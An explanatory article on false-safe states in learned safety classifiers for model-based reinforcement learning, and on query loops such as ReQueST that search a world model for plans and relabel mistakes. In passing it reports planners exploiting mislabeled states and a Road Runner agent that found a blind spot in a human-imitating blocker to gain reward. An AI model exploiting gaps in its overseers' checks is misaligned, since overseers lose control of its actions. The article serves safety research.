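# Using a planner to find and relabel unsafe states that a learned world model marks as safe

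## What is a false-safe state, and why does a planner find it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act to collect reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the results of its actions, then searches those predictions for a plan that scores well. Designers who want the agent to avoid danger often add a learned classifier that marks states as safe or unsafe. The learned predictions and the classifier's labels are both sometimes wrong. If the classifier marks a dangerous shortcut as safe, a plan that takes the shortcut looks best, so the search tends to return it.

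Engineers can use this tendency to find and correct the classifier's mistakes. They run the search inside the learned model, where unsafe plans cause no harm, have a person or a trusted simulator check the resulting plans, and correct the classifier wherever the check contradicts it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST).

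### World model, planner and safety label

A world model learns to predict what the environment will do next, given a state and an action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes its two usual parts. An encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of a robot's joints, into a vector of numbers called the latent state. A transition model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined trajectory, a sequence of future states that the robot may never have visited. In the paper's simulated driving task, a latent state of 544 numbers represented a 128-by-128-pixel image and the car's heading.

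The planner searches over action sequences. Most planners of this kind use model predictive control (MPC). They run candidate sequences through the world model for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and pick the one with the highest predicted total reward. In ReQueST that total is r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H), where s₀ is the current state, every later s is a predicted state, each a is an action, H is the horizon and r is the learned reward. The agent carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. The simplest search method is random shooting, which draws a number of random action sequences and keeps the best. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used this method. Planning again at every step corrects for drift in the predictions but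 not for a wrong safety label, because the mislabeled state gets the same score each time.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, scores them in the world model, refits the distribution to the best few, and draws again. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a CEM planner that draws 300 sequences in each of 30 iterations, refits to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and returns the mean of the distribution as its plan. It scores 9,000 sequences in total, many of them variations on those that scored well in early iterations.

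The safety label comes from a classifier that marks a state as safe or unsafe, usually from the latent state. People often label the classifier's training examples. For a robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues hand-marked the observations in recorded trajectories that showed a failure, and trained a small network on them. A planner can discard any candidate plan that touches an unsafe state, or penalize it in the score. ReQueST uses the label in the score. Its classifier sorts each transition from one state to the next into good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward.

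### False-safe states and false alarms

A false-safe state is an unsafe state that the safety label marks as safe. The opposite error is a false alarm, a safe state that the label marks as unsafe. The papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which are less helpful because their meaning depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. For Reddy and colleagues, a false positive is an unsafe or neutral state classed as good, while in work on classifiers that detect catastrophes, a missed catastrophe is a false negative.

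Counting false-safe states also requires a definition of "unsafe in truth". Nakamura and colleagues distinguish states in which the failure has happened from states in which it has become unavoidable. In one simulated sequence, a robot arm knocked two standing blocks, and their classifier of visible failures flagged only the last frame, step 28, when the blocks had fallen. A second network, trained to estimate whether any action could still prevent the failure, flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip. A "safe" label at step 20 is therefore correct under the first definition but false-safe under the second.

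Both kinds of error can occur when the latent state is missing the same piece of information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with one block placed at random. The camera image showed the block, but the world model's encoder had not kept it in the latent state. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. Their classifier, which judged a push from the latent state, gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It marked both pushes as dangerous in 484 pairs, producing 484 false alarms, and both as safe in the other 116, missing 116 dangerous pushes. More labels would hardly have helped, because the two scenes in each pair had almost identical latent states.

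False alarms also limit what the agent can do. A designer could eliminate every false-safe state by marking every state unsafe, but the agent would then do nothing. When Mootz and colleagues used this classifier to check the planner's actions before applying them to the ball, collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 3%, but the planner reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% without the check.

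### Why average accuracy misleads

Nakamura and colleagues report that, in the driving task, their safety monitor correctly classified 97.6% of the car's possible positions and headings. Another 2.1% were false alarms, and 0.3% were false-safe, meaning unsafe but marked as safe. These percentages count every state equally, but a planner looks for the highest score, and a false-safe state on a high-reward route scores high because it is wrongly labeled safe.

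The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one that passes through a false-safe state, even if the state's label stays the same. Suppose that 1% of the plans it might draw pass through a rewarding false-safe state, and that any such plan outscores all the others. If the planner draws 300 candidates independently, the chance that all of them miss the state is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that at least one passes through it is therefore about 95%, and the planner then chooses such a plan. With 10 candidates the chance would be just under 10%, and with 100 about 63%.

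The planner selects a plan through a false-safe state only if the plan also looks rewarding. A false-safe state in a corner away from any reward could also lie on 1% of the candidate plans, but the planner would not choose them.

The independence assumption matters more, and real candidates don't satisfy it. If the 300 plans are 30 groups of ten identical copies, only 30 draws count and the chance drops to about 26%. If all 300 are copies of one plan, it is 1%, so this kind of clustering lowers the odds of a hit within a single batch. In CEM, each batch also depends on the one before. Once a plan through the false-safe state enters the best 30, it shifts the next batch towards itself, and the share of candidates that pass through the state can climb far above 1%. If the early batches all miss, the search may settle elsewhere and never reach the state. The 95% figure therefore illustrates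 how quickly the odds can grow, but it is not an estimate for any particular planner.

A model's estimates of its own uncertainty have the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a model can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its stated confidence matches its error rate, but not on the plans that a planner selects. An average can also hide a higher error rate for one type of hazard. Mootz and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it should accept about 2% of hazards, and on test data it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Their statistical bound holds for hazards like those in the recorded data, which came from random actions. They leave extending it to a planner's proposals for future work.

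### The loop on a small grid

The remedy uses the search to find its own bad choices before the agent acts on them. One round has three steps, and the fourth starts the next round:

1. Search the world model for the trajectory that scores best under the current safety label.
2. Ask a labeller (a person, a trusted simulator or a real test) which states on that trajectory are unsafe.
3. Add the answers to the training data and retrain the label.
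4. Search again with the new label.

The trajectory shown to the labeller is a query, and a query whose true label contradicts the current safety label is a counterexample.

An agent on a grid of three rows and five columns must get from S to G, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. It gains 10 points for reaching G, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 for entering a cell labelled unsafe. X and H are both hazards, but H is wrongly labelled safe. The asterisks show the plan, which goes through H in the left-hand grid.

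```
Before relabelling      After relabelling

.  .  .  .  .           .  *  *  *  .
S  *  H  *  G           S  *  X  *  G
.  X  .  .  .           .  X  .  .  .
```

The label is correct for 14 of the 15 cells, or 93%. A cell picked at random has a one in fifteen chance of being the mislabelled one, but the planner goes through that cell every time, because the straight route takes four moves and every other route takes at least six. The plan's predicted score is 10 − 4 = 6, but its true score, which includes the hazard penalty, is −94. The labeller checks the plan and marks the middle cell as unsafe. After retraining, H has become an X, and the best plan goes over the top in six moves for a score of 4. The predicted score has dropped by 2 and the true score has risen by 98. The labeller finds nothing wrong with the new plan, so no counterexamples remain in this small example.

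A false alarm would be harder to find. Suppose the label had also marked the harmless top middle cell as unsafe. The first plan goes straight across and never touches that cell, so nobody asks about it. After the relabelling, every route across incurs at least one penalty, so a planner that can stand still without penalty will do so. Searching for high reward finds errors that make a route look better than it is but leaves the opposite errors in place, which is one reason ReQueST has other query rules.

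The grid also makes step 3 look more effective than it would be with a neural network. The grid's label works like a table, so correcting one entry doesn't change the others. Training a neural network on one new answer changes its output for many nearby states. This can fix other errors or create new ones, so the next search may find a false-safe state that did not exist in the previous round.

### Where the idea came from

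The loop is a form of active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that a person labels. In query synthesis, the learner constructs those examples from scratch. Reddy and colleagues cite Huijser and van Gemert's (2017) work on active learning with deep generative models as an inspiration.

The safety side came from human oversight of reinforcement learning. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched agents play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person and take over. It prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, an early version kept deaths low for some 16 million frames, but then they climbed almost to the level of an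 agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, and the Blocker did not stop it. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where points came more easily. The agent had no planner, but by trial and error it had in effect found a false-safe state that led to more reward. The team then did something close to one round of the loop by hand, spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames and retraining the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

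Saunders and colleagues also worked out why waiting for catastrophes to turn up takes so much human time. The time needed is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier must learn from. For *Pong* that came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, about four hours. An agent that already avoided the danger would show perhaps one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. To reduce this time, they suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early, questioning the human selectively, and using world models from which an agent could learn what is dangerous without trying it.

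Prakash and colleagues combined human blocking with a learned dynamics model and a random-shooting planner. On a four-by-four grid with fire cells, their agent entered the fire 49 times during training without a blocking classifier and 7 times with one. A conventional agent without a model entered it 162 times without the classifier and 54 times with it. The planning agent still entered the fire in the environment itself, because it carried out the planner's actions there while it learned.

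ReQueST looks for unsafe states in trajectories that it generates with a learned world model. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), DeepMind's plain-language account of the method, explains that when people judge only what an agent has actually done, the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it. ReQueST instead asks the user to label every transition in the generated trajectories, retrains, and repeats until the user is satisfied with the result. Only then does an agent act on it. Reddy and colleagues used random actions to collect the world model's training data, and they accept that this exploration may itself reach unsafe states. They suggest reusing the model for many later tasks, so that the risk isn't repeated for each one, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

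Research on human blocking continued separately. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews it and finds that the systems generally still need an operator to watch the agent, decide when to step in and supply the corrective action.

### Label, prediction, answer

If the agent on the grid still ends up in the hazard, the safety label may be wrong. In the worked example, the world model correctly predicts a step into the middle cell, but the classifier marks that cell as safe. Relabelling fixes this if the latent state contains enough information to distinguish the cell from a harmless one.

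Correcting a wrong prediction takes better data about how the agent moves, not new labels. The world model might predict that the agent goes safely over the top when in fact it slips down into the hazard. Every cell on the imagined route is then safe and correctly labelled, so a labeller who inspects the route will confirm the labels, and retraining on those answers will not correct the prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that prediction errors of this kind can make a safety check too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. A planner can exploit these errors just as it exploits a bad label. This is called model exploitation, and Tian and colleagues have measured it in released world models.

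The labeller can also be wrong. If a person mistakes the hazard for an empty cell, the error enters the training data, and the classifier learns to repeat it in the next round. Labelling errors can be hard to tell apart from classifier errors, as in *Road Runner*. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the agent's odd position at the top of the screen had fooled the classifier, but deaths fell after they corrected human labelling mistakes, so both may have contributed. Wang and colleagues propose tracing a failure to the earliest point at which something safety-relevant went wrong, and they caution that a collision alone cannot identify that point. The loop therefore needs to record the world model's prediction, the label, the labeller's answer, and where the agent actually went.

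## How does the loop choose which imagined trajectories to ask about?

A world model can generate far more trajectories than anyone could label, so each round needs a query rule, a score for picking the few to label. Ideally the score would measure the value of information, meaning how much better the agent would perform once the classifier had learned from the label. Reddy and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this for a realistic task, because it requires averaging over all possible trajectories and finding the best behaviour again for each updated reward model. The designer also may not know what environment the agent will be used in. ReQueST uses four simpler scores instead. Each exposes different mistakes, but the four together still miss some.

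### How ReQueST builds a query

ReQueST starts from a model of which trajectories are plausible. Fitted to recorded behaviour, this model gives a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T) the likelihood

```
p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · p(s_T | s_(T−1), a_(T−1))
```

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the world model's probability for the next state, given the previous state and action. The product doesn't include the probability of the actions themselves, so a car swerving off the road for no reason doesn't lower a trajectory's likelihood, as long as the car then moves as a swerving car would. This helps a search for danger, since dangerous actions may be rare in the recorded data.

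The classifier that sorts transitions into good, neutral and unsafe is an ensemble. Reddy and colleagues used four small neural networks, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. ReQueST averages their class probabilities and turns the average into a reward:

```
r = p(good) · R_good + p(neutral) · R_neutral + p(unsafe) · R_unsafe
```

The designer sets the three constants, and they can determine whether a probably unsafe transition gets a negative or a positive reward. In a navigation test task, where a point must reach a goal region and avoid a trap, the constants were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. In *Car Racing*, a driving game seen from above, they were 10, 0 and −1, to avoid making the car overcautious. Suppose the ensemble rates a transition as 80% likely to be unsafe and 20% likely to be good. Its reward is 0.2 − 8 = −7.8 under the navigation constants.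 Under the *Car Racing* constants it is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is higher than the reward of 0 for a transition that is certain to be neutral.

The query is then the trajectory that solves

```
maximise over τ:   J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)
```

where J is the query rule and λ, a number that is zero or larger, sets how much plausibility counts. All the parts are differentiable, so ReQueST can start from some trajectory and adjust it step by step in the direction that raises the total. It makes the adjustments in the latent space, and a decoder converts the latent states back into images for the labeller.

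Every round produces one query for each of the four rules. A *Car Racing* query has 50 transitions, so a round requires 200 labels. A navigation query has only one transition, so a round requires four. Before the first round, Reddy and colleagues trained the classifiers on a small set of labelled, deliberately mediocre demonstrations.

### The four query rules

**Maximum disagreement.** This rule looks for transitions on which the classifiers differ:

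```
J_u(τ) = average over the transitions in τ of   (1/m) · Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)
```

The ensemble has m classifiers, pᵢ is the set of three class probabilities from classifier i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over the ensemble. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the classes of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / p̄). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

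Take two classifiers and one transition:

| | Good | Neutral | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

For classifier 1 the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.45), or 0.46 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.31. Classifier 2 has the first and third probabilities swapped, so its divergence is also 0.31, and the disagreement score is 0.31. The maximum score for two classifiers is ln 2, about 0.69, when each is certain of a different class.

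The score would be zero if both classifiers had output 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, even though neither distinguished good from unsafe. It would also be zero if both gave "good" a probability of 0.98 and the state were actually unsafe.

The maximum-reward rule scores a trajectory τ by its total predicted reward, J₊(τ) = Σ r, and the minimum-reward rule uses the negative of that score, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ).

**Novelty.** This rule ignores the predicted classes and moves away from whatever the labeller has already seen:

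```
J_n(τ) = average over labelled trajectories τ′ of  d(τ, τ′)
d(τ, τ′) = average over all pairs of states of  −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖)
```

Here f(s) is the latent vector of state s. A pair of identical states contributes −1, a pair at distance 1 contributes −0.37, and a pair at distance 5 contributes −0.007. Beyond that, extra distance barely changes the contribution.

Because the novelty score averages over all the trajectories the labeller has seen, it can rank an exact copy of one above a new state. Suppose the labeller has seen 100 single-state trajectories, one of them far from the other 99. An exact copy of that one scores about −0.01, while a new state at distance 4 from all 100 scores lower, at −0.018. This may be one reason why novelty queries became repetitive when Reddy and colleagues tried the rule on images of handwritten digits. They value the rule mainly for the early rounds,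 before the classifiers' disagreement is very informative.

### How far a query may depart from the world model

The constant λ sets how much weight the loop gives to a trajectory's plausibility relative to how revealing the query would be. Suppose one candidate trajectory has J = 8 and a log-likelihood of −40, and another has J = 5 and a log-likelihood of −10. With λ = 0.05, their scores (J plus λ times the log-likelihood) are 6 and 4.5, so the loop picks the less plausible candidate. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0 and 3, so it picks the more plausible one.

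The choice of trajectories also depends on which variables the optimiser can change. In collocation, it can change every state and action, and the world model affects the result only through the log-likelihood term. At λ = 0, a state need not follow from the one before it, so the trajectory can jump to any state the latent space can represent. In shooting, the optimiser chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the world model computes every later state. Reddy and colleagues write this setting as λ = ∞ because the trajectory cannot depart from the predicted transitions.

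In the navigation task, the point starts in the lower left corner of a unit square, the trap lies towards the upper right, and the top speed is 0.01 per step. A one-step query made by shooting therefore cannot get near the trap, whereas collocation with λ = 0 can place the next state inside it. The researchers built the task as a sanity check in which free states should outperform shooting. For *Car Racing* they chose shooting, because free states produced trajectories that made no sense to a viewer.

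Planning with free states can miss false-safe states. In the grid example, the planner went through the mislabelled cell H only because H lay on the shortest route to G. A maximum-reward trajectory with free states can jump straight to G, so the labeller never sees H. A trajectory made by shooting has to move through the cells in between, including H. Collocation can find hazards that the classifier mistakes for something good, but it usually finds a hazard mistaken for a neutral state only if the trajectory has to pass through that state.

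*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used shooting throughout. It kept the two reward rules and dropped disagreement and novelty. The agent collected apples in a simulated arena with a cliff edge or with blocks that it must not touch. The researchers trained the first reward model on a person's scores for 500 trajectories made from random actions. They then computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each action, through the reward model and the world model, and used it to make 100 trajectories with high predicted reward and 100 with low.

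Such a search needs a score that changes when the actions change slightly. The person drew a curve of how good each moment was, rather than sorting moments into three classes. The curve rose as the agent neared an apple and fell near danger. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that class labels would make the optimisation harder, because most small changes to the actions would not change the score. They couldn't test this because the reward models they trained on class labels were too poor.

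The deployed agent in this study maximised a slightly different score from the query search. At deployment, the planner drew 128 random action sequences and added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the agent seemed to have eaten an apple. The query search followed gradients and left the bonus out. The deployed planner could therefore choose a trajectory that leads to a hazard and is attractive only because of the bonus, even though that hazard had never appeared in a query. The two searches need to use the same score for the queries to anticipate the planner's choices.

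### Which errors each rule can find

| Query rule | Where its queries go | What it can expose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward | States classed as good, and the way to them | False-safe states that look rewarding | False alarms, and false-safe states away from any reward |
| Minimum reward | States classed most firmly as unsafe | False alarms | False-safe states |
| Disagreement | Borders between the classes | Either error, where the classifiers differ | Errors that all the classifiers share |
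| Novelty | States far from the labelled data | Either error, where labels are scarce | Errors close to the labelled data |

Reddy and colleagues plotted where the queries landed in the navigation task. The demonstrations had covered neutral states in the lower left and some good states further up and to the right, inside the goal, so the classifiers extrapolated that states even further in that direction would be better. The first maximum-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, beyond the goal, and the labeller marked them as neutral. After a few more queries, the maximum-reward queries stayed inside the goal and the minimum-reward queries inside the trap. Disagreement queries clustered around the edges of both regions and made the learned boundaries more precise. Novelty queries landed in the corners of the map, and their labels showed that neither region extended that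 far.

Those first maximum-reward queries found an error that disagreement might have missed. All four networks learn from the same labels. If those labels contain no example of a hazard, all four networks may assign it to the most similar class in the labels, which leaves the disagreement score close to zero. A maximum-reward search doesn't depend on disagreement, so it still leads to the hazard as long as the mistaken class has a high reward.

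The score is an average over the trajectory, which also dilutes isolated disagreement. If one of 50 transitions scores 0.31 and the rest score 0, the trajectory scores only 0.006. A trajectory scores higher if it stays where disagreement is high. That fits the *Car Racing* queries, in which the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.

The reward rules look for extremes, so they can miss errors with less extreme predictions. Once the ensemble gives the real goal a 0.99 probability of being good, the maximum-reward query selects it over a hazard with a 0.9 probability of being good wherever a trajectory can reach either. The hazard stays hidden until the start position or the route puts the goal out of reach. Similarly, a real hazard with a 0.99 probability of being unsafe outscores a false alarm at 0.7, so the minimum-reward query may return to the same hazard round after round.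 Gradient searches often stop at a local peak, so starting them from different trajectories can add some variety. Reddy and colleagues suggest adding rules together, for instance J₊ + J_n, which would favour trajectories that are both rewarding and new, but their experiments kept the rules separate.

Confirming known hazards is still useful, because unsafe states are rare in ordinary driving and a classifier trained on very few of them learns to recognize them poorly. The minimum-reward rule supplies more examples, and it was the most important of the four rules in *Car Racing*.

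### Safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

ReQueST includes safety in the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for stepping through a state that the classifier already marks as unsafe. In the grid example after relabelling, if the penalty for an unsafe cell were 1 instead of 100, the straight route through the middle would score 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, while the detour over the top would score 4. The planner would choose the straight route, even though its unsafe cell is already labelled correctly. The labeller would confirm the label, retraining would change nothing, and the next round would produce the same query. This could happen with the *Car Racing* constants, because the reward for one new patch of road equals the penalty for ten steps on the grass.

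The alternative is to make safety a condition that every state on the trajectory must meet:

```
choose a₀, …, a_(T−1) to maximise   Σ g(s_t, a_t)
subject to   s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)          for every step
and          p(unsafe | s_t) ≤ α            for every state
```

Here g is the task reward excluding safety, f is the world model's prediction, and α is the threshold at which the label switches from safe to unsafe. The safety label marks every state on such a query as safe, so any state the labeller marks unsafe is by definition a false-safe state. The loop doesn't request labels for hazards the classifier already knows. On the grid, the constrained planner takes the detour after the relabelling, no matter how large a penalty would have been.

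A very large penalty behaves differently from a constraint. If the penalty for an unsafe state is 1,000 points, a state with a 2% chance of being unsafe has an expected penalty of 20, and the planner will take a long detour to avoid it. The constraint lets the planner through that state without penalty and, if α is 0.5, does the same for a state with a 40% chance of being unsafe. A constrained search will often end up just under the threshold, where a small error in the classifier is enough to let a hazard through. This is useful for choosing queries but dangerous in a deployed agent. The query search and the deployed planner should still use the same α, because otherwise the loop will correct different labels from the ones the agent relies on.

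The constraint also makes false alarms harder to deal with. If a false alarm blocks the last route to G, the planner stays put, as it did on the grid under the large penalty, and raising the reward at G doesn't change that. With a small penalty instead, the planner could still propose a route through the wrongly marked state, which may expose the error. A loop that uses constrained queries therefore also needs something like the minimum-reward rule.

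Rahtz and colleagues say that a comparison with a learned constraint would be well worth making, but they did not run one. Work on choosing single measurements rather than trajectories has used learned constraints for longer. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) describes the standard version, which picks the point with the highest query score among those whose predicted probability of being safe is at least 1 − γ, where γ is the risk the designer will tolerate. Solving that problem again for each query is slow, so the paper trains a neural network on simulated functions beforehand, and the network then proposes each query in a single pass.

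The constraint keeps queries safe when someone has to carry out the measurement on a real machine. For imagined trajectories, it only keeps the labeller from spending time on known hazards.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) asks people for demonstrations instead of labels. The algorithm chooses each demonstration's start and end points so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary of the forbidden region, which reveals where that boundary is. Both points must be safe with at least a set probability, according to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point.

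### Asking only about trajectories that are new

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) combines a learned constraint with a query rule that automatically makes fewer queries over time. The agent is given the task reward but not told which states are unsafe. In each round, it acts in a training environment, an evaluator labels some of the resulting trajectories, and a classifier learns from the labels. The agent then improves its behaviour while keeping the predicted number of unsafe steps below a limit. The trajectories come from the environment, not from a world model, so the agent enters the unsafe states it learns about.

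The loop sends a trajectory to the evaluator if it contains at least e new states, where e is a number that the designer picks. A state counts as new if no state with the same code has yet gone to the evaluator. The algorithm computes a state's code by multiplying the state by a matrix of random numbers and keeping only the signs of the result, so states that point in similar directions tend to get the same code. As the agent covers its surroundings, fewer trajectories qualify, so the number of questions falls without anyone having to set a schedule.

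ReQueST's novelty rule has no such brake. It always returns the trajectory that scores highest, however familiar that trajectory may be.

In one comparison, Chirra and colleagues tested the counting rule against rules that picked trajectories at random or picked those on which a single classifier was least certain. The counting rule did best, even though it asked about an average of 1,950 trajectories and the competing rules were given 2,000 each. They left out ensembles because training several networks takes a lot of compute, so the result doesn't show how counting would fare against ReQueST's disagreement rule. The comparison also used only three random seeds, and a script with access to the true hazards replaced the human evaluator.

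The rule sent between about 650 and about 7,900 trajectories for labelling, depending on the task. The fewest were in a task where a jointed swimmer must not go past a line, and the most were in one where a robot must reach a goal among small obstacles. Labelling every trajectory would have meant labelling tens of thousands.

The loop can run out of new codes while the model still has errors. Doubling every coordinate of a state leaves all the signs unchanged, so a state and its double share a code. If a slow, harmless state has already gone to the evaluator, a faster one in the same direction may not count as new. The designer can use longer codes to separate states more finely, but the loop then has to ask more questions.

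Two features of the method also bias its errors towards false alarms. First, Chirra and colleagues often asked for one label per segment to reduce the evaluator's work, and a segment counts as unsafe if any state in it is. In about half of their tasks, the segment was a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. Second, the classifier treats every state in a segment as having the segment's label. A harmless state that appears in 30 unsafe segments and 20 safe ones therefore gets an estimated probability of being safe of 20/50, or 0.4, and the classifier marks it as unsafe. With enough data, the classifier can't make the opposite error of marking an unsafe state as safe, because an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe.

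The agent's behaviour then tends to preserve these false alarms. When the classifier overestimates the danger of a region, the agent stays away and collects no evidence that would correct the error. Underestimates are easier to correct because the agent enters the region, the evaluator objects and the classifier improves. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their agents were overcautious when they kept only recent feedback. ReQueST's maximum-reward rule is one-sided in the same way, and their method has no minimum-reward rule to offset this.

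### Asking only about states that the task needs

Selecting by novelty prioritizes every unfamiliar state, including states that no sensible plan would visit. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) instead uses the search's goal to choose queries, with an algorithm called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). An ordinary search algorithm that ignores safety proposes the next state to try, and GoOSE queries only to determine whether that state is safe. If it is, the search goes ahead. If GoOSE can't establish that the state is safe, it rejects the state and the search algorithm proposes another.

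The questions are real measurements, so each has to be safe as well. GoOSE keeps track of two sets of states: a pessimistic set, which is safe even if the unknown safety function is as bad as the data allow, and an optimistic set, which might still prove safe. Both rest on the assumption that safety changes smoothly. If L is the fastest rate at which the safety margin can change with distance, then a state x belongs to the pessimistic set when some known safe state z satisfies

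```
lower bound on the margin at z  −  L × distance(x, z)  ≥  0
```

For the optimistic set, GoOSE replaces the lower bound with the upper bound and subtracts a small tolerance ε.

Suppose the margin at z lies between 0.4 and 0.9, L is 1 and ε is 0.1. A state 0.3 away has a margin of at least 0.1 and is safe to visit. For a state 0.7 away, the lower bound is −0.3, which doesn't prove the state safe, but the upper bound is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.1, so more measurements at z still could. For a state 0.9 away, the upper bound is −0.1, so no measurement at z could prove it safe, and GoOSE drops it unless another safe state lies closer. GoOSE then measures states where the result could bring the proposal within reach, starting with the one whose margin is least certain. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) restates the algorithm and calls these points "expansionist" because each one may enlarge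 the area known to be safe.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE visits only safe states, and that in the worst case it needs no more measurements than their bound for exploring every state it can safely reach. The proof requires an initial set of states known to be safe. In their experiments, they replaced some theoretical quantities with practical ones, including a fixed width for the error margins, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those runs.

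GoOSE was tested on 64 simulated rover routes across 16 sites on Mars, where the danger was a slope too steep to climb. To find a first safe path, it needed 30% as many measurements as an earlier algorithm that maps the safe area without regard to the destination. A third algorithm, which does take the destination into account, needed 38% as many. This third algorithm drove the rover much less while exploring, but it used about five times as much computation per step as the earlier algorithm, whereas GoOSE used 38% as much.

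Most of this machinery is unnecessary when the exploration is imaginary, because the loop can show the labeller a doubtful state directly instead of approaching it through safe neighbours. The machinery would also be hard to carry over, since a neural classifier has no reliable value for L. The idea of choosing questions based on the task does carry over. Maximum-reward and constrained queries already work this way, because they cover only the states on a route that the planner would choose.

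That works less well if the task changes. In ReQueST's navigation experiment, the agent learned from one corner of the map and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to the trap. Plans from the original corner rarely go near the trap, so labelling only those plans would have left it unlabelled. Querying only what the task requires saves labels when the task is fixed, but an agent whose starting points or goals may change also needs queries about other trajectories.

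### Letting a person look for the trajectories

Optimising trajectories is slow in long or visually complex tasks. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) criticises ReQueST for making its user wait through a long cycle of optimising, labelling and retraining. It makes the same criticism of MoP-RL, a later method that generates trajectories with the cross-entropy method and asks for preferences between them. The cross-entropy search adds computing time, but it has the advantage of resembling the planners that many agents use.

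Their own method, DROPJ, has no query optimiser and instead has a person play inside the world model for a few minutes, free to crash. The system cuts the recording into segments, draws random pairs and asks which segment the person prefers and whether safety was the reason. A preference based on safety can count for more in training than an ordinary one, for instance with a target of 1 instead of 0.75. The tests used *Car Racing* and a harder version with potholes and other cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that, in experiments with real users, generating trajectories this way took significantly less computing time than other methods and sometimes also improved the agent's performance.

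A human player knows what a crash looks like and can cause one immediately, while a random search may take a long time to find one. But the player finishes before the reward model exists, so they can't target the unsafe states that the trained model wrongly marks as safe, and the method doesn't search for those states afterwards.

Rahtz and colleagues avoided this problem when checking the reward model, but they didn't use the same method for training. They steered through the world model by keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward overlaid on the picture. A person could, for example, walk up to an apple behind a closed gate and immediately see whether the predicted reward changed.

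## What happened when the loop was run?

Reddy and colleagues presented the first tests of ReQueST at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, using programs in place of human labellers. Rahtz and colleagues followed in 2022 with tests that used human labellers and a 3D environment. Both teams report far fewer unsafe events than with the comparison methods. It is less clear how much of the reduction came from searching for plans that a planner would rate highly.

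### Tests with a simulated labeller

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two simpler ways of collecting queries. In one, an agent acted in the training environment, aiming for whatever the current reward model scored highly, and the labeller judged what it did. In the other, the agent acted at random. Both baselines could only produce queries about states that an agent reached during training.

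The handwritten digit experiment involved no planning. The classifier had to name digits from 0 to 4, but the training environment supplied only digits from 5 to 9, so the baseline never got a label for a 3. ReQueST generated its own images with a generator that the researchers had trained on all ten digits, so its queries could include a 3. ReQueST did much better, as one would expect from this setup.

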